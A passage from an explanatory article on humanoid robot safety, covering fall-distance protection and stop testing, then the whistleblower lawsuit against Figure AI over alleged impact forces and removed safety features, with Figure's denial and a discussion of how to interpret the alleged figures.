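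Until a dedicated standard is in use, the most dependable protection is to keep people beyond the distance the robot could reach by falling. Where people have to come closer, engineers need to test the whole stopping sequence, including with a heavy load, on a slope and after a motor has failed. A backup battery can give the robot enough power to sit down if the main supply fails.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

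A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian humanoid robot company, includes specific claims about how hard a humanoid robot can hit. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

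Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in impact tests in July 2025 the robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his estimate, that was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside the robot, and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door.

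Gruendel also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents when he arrived, and that it largely abandoned a project to add an emergency stop for employees working near the robots. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, reports a further allegation that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). None of the claims had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

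Even if the figures are accurate, they are hard to interpret without knowing which pain threshold Gruendel used. Twenty times the specification's value would be 1,300 N for clamping the face but 5,600 N for an impact to the hand.

The allegations also do not establish what limits the robot had. Engineers may remove limits for an impact test to find out the most a machine can do, so the result need not reflect normal operation. The refrigerator incident is just as unclear, because the robot could have malfunctioned by exceeding its limits or while staying within them. The robot's logs might show which happened, if they recorded the commanded speed, the measured speed and the limits in force. Figure would have needed tighter limits or more distance between the robot and its employees if the punch was within the limits, and would have needed to find out which layer failed if it was not.
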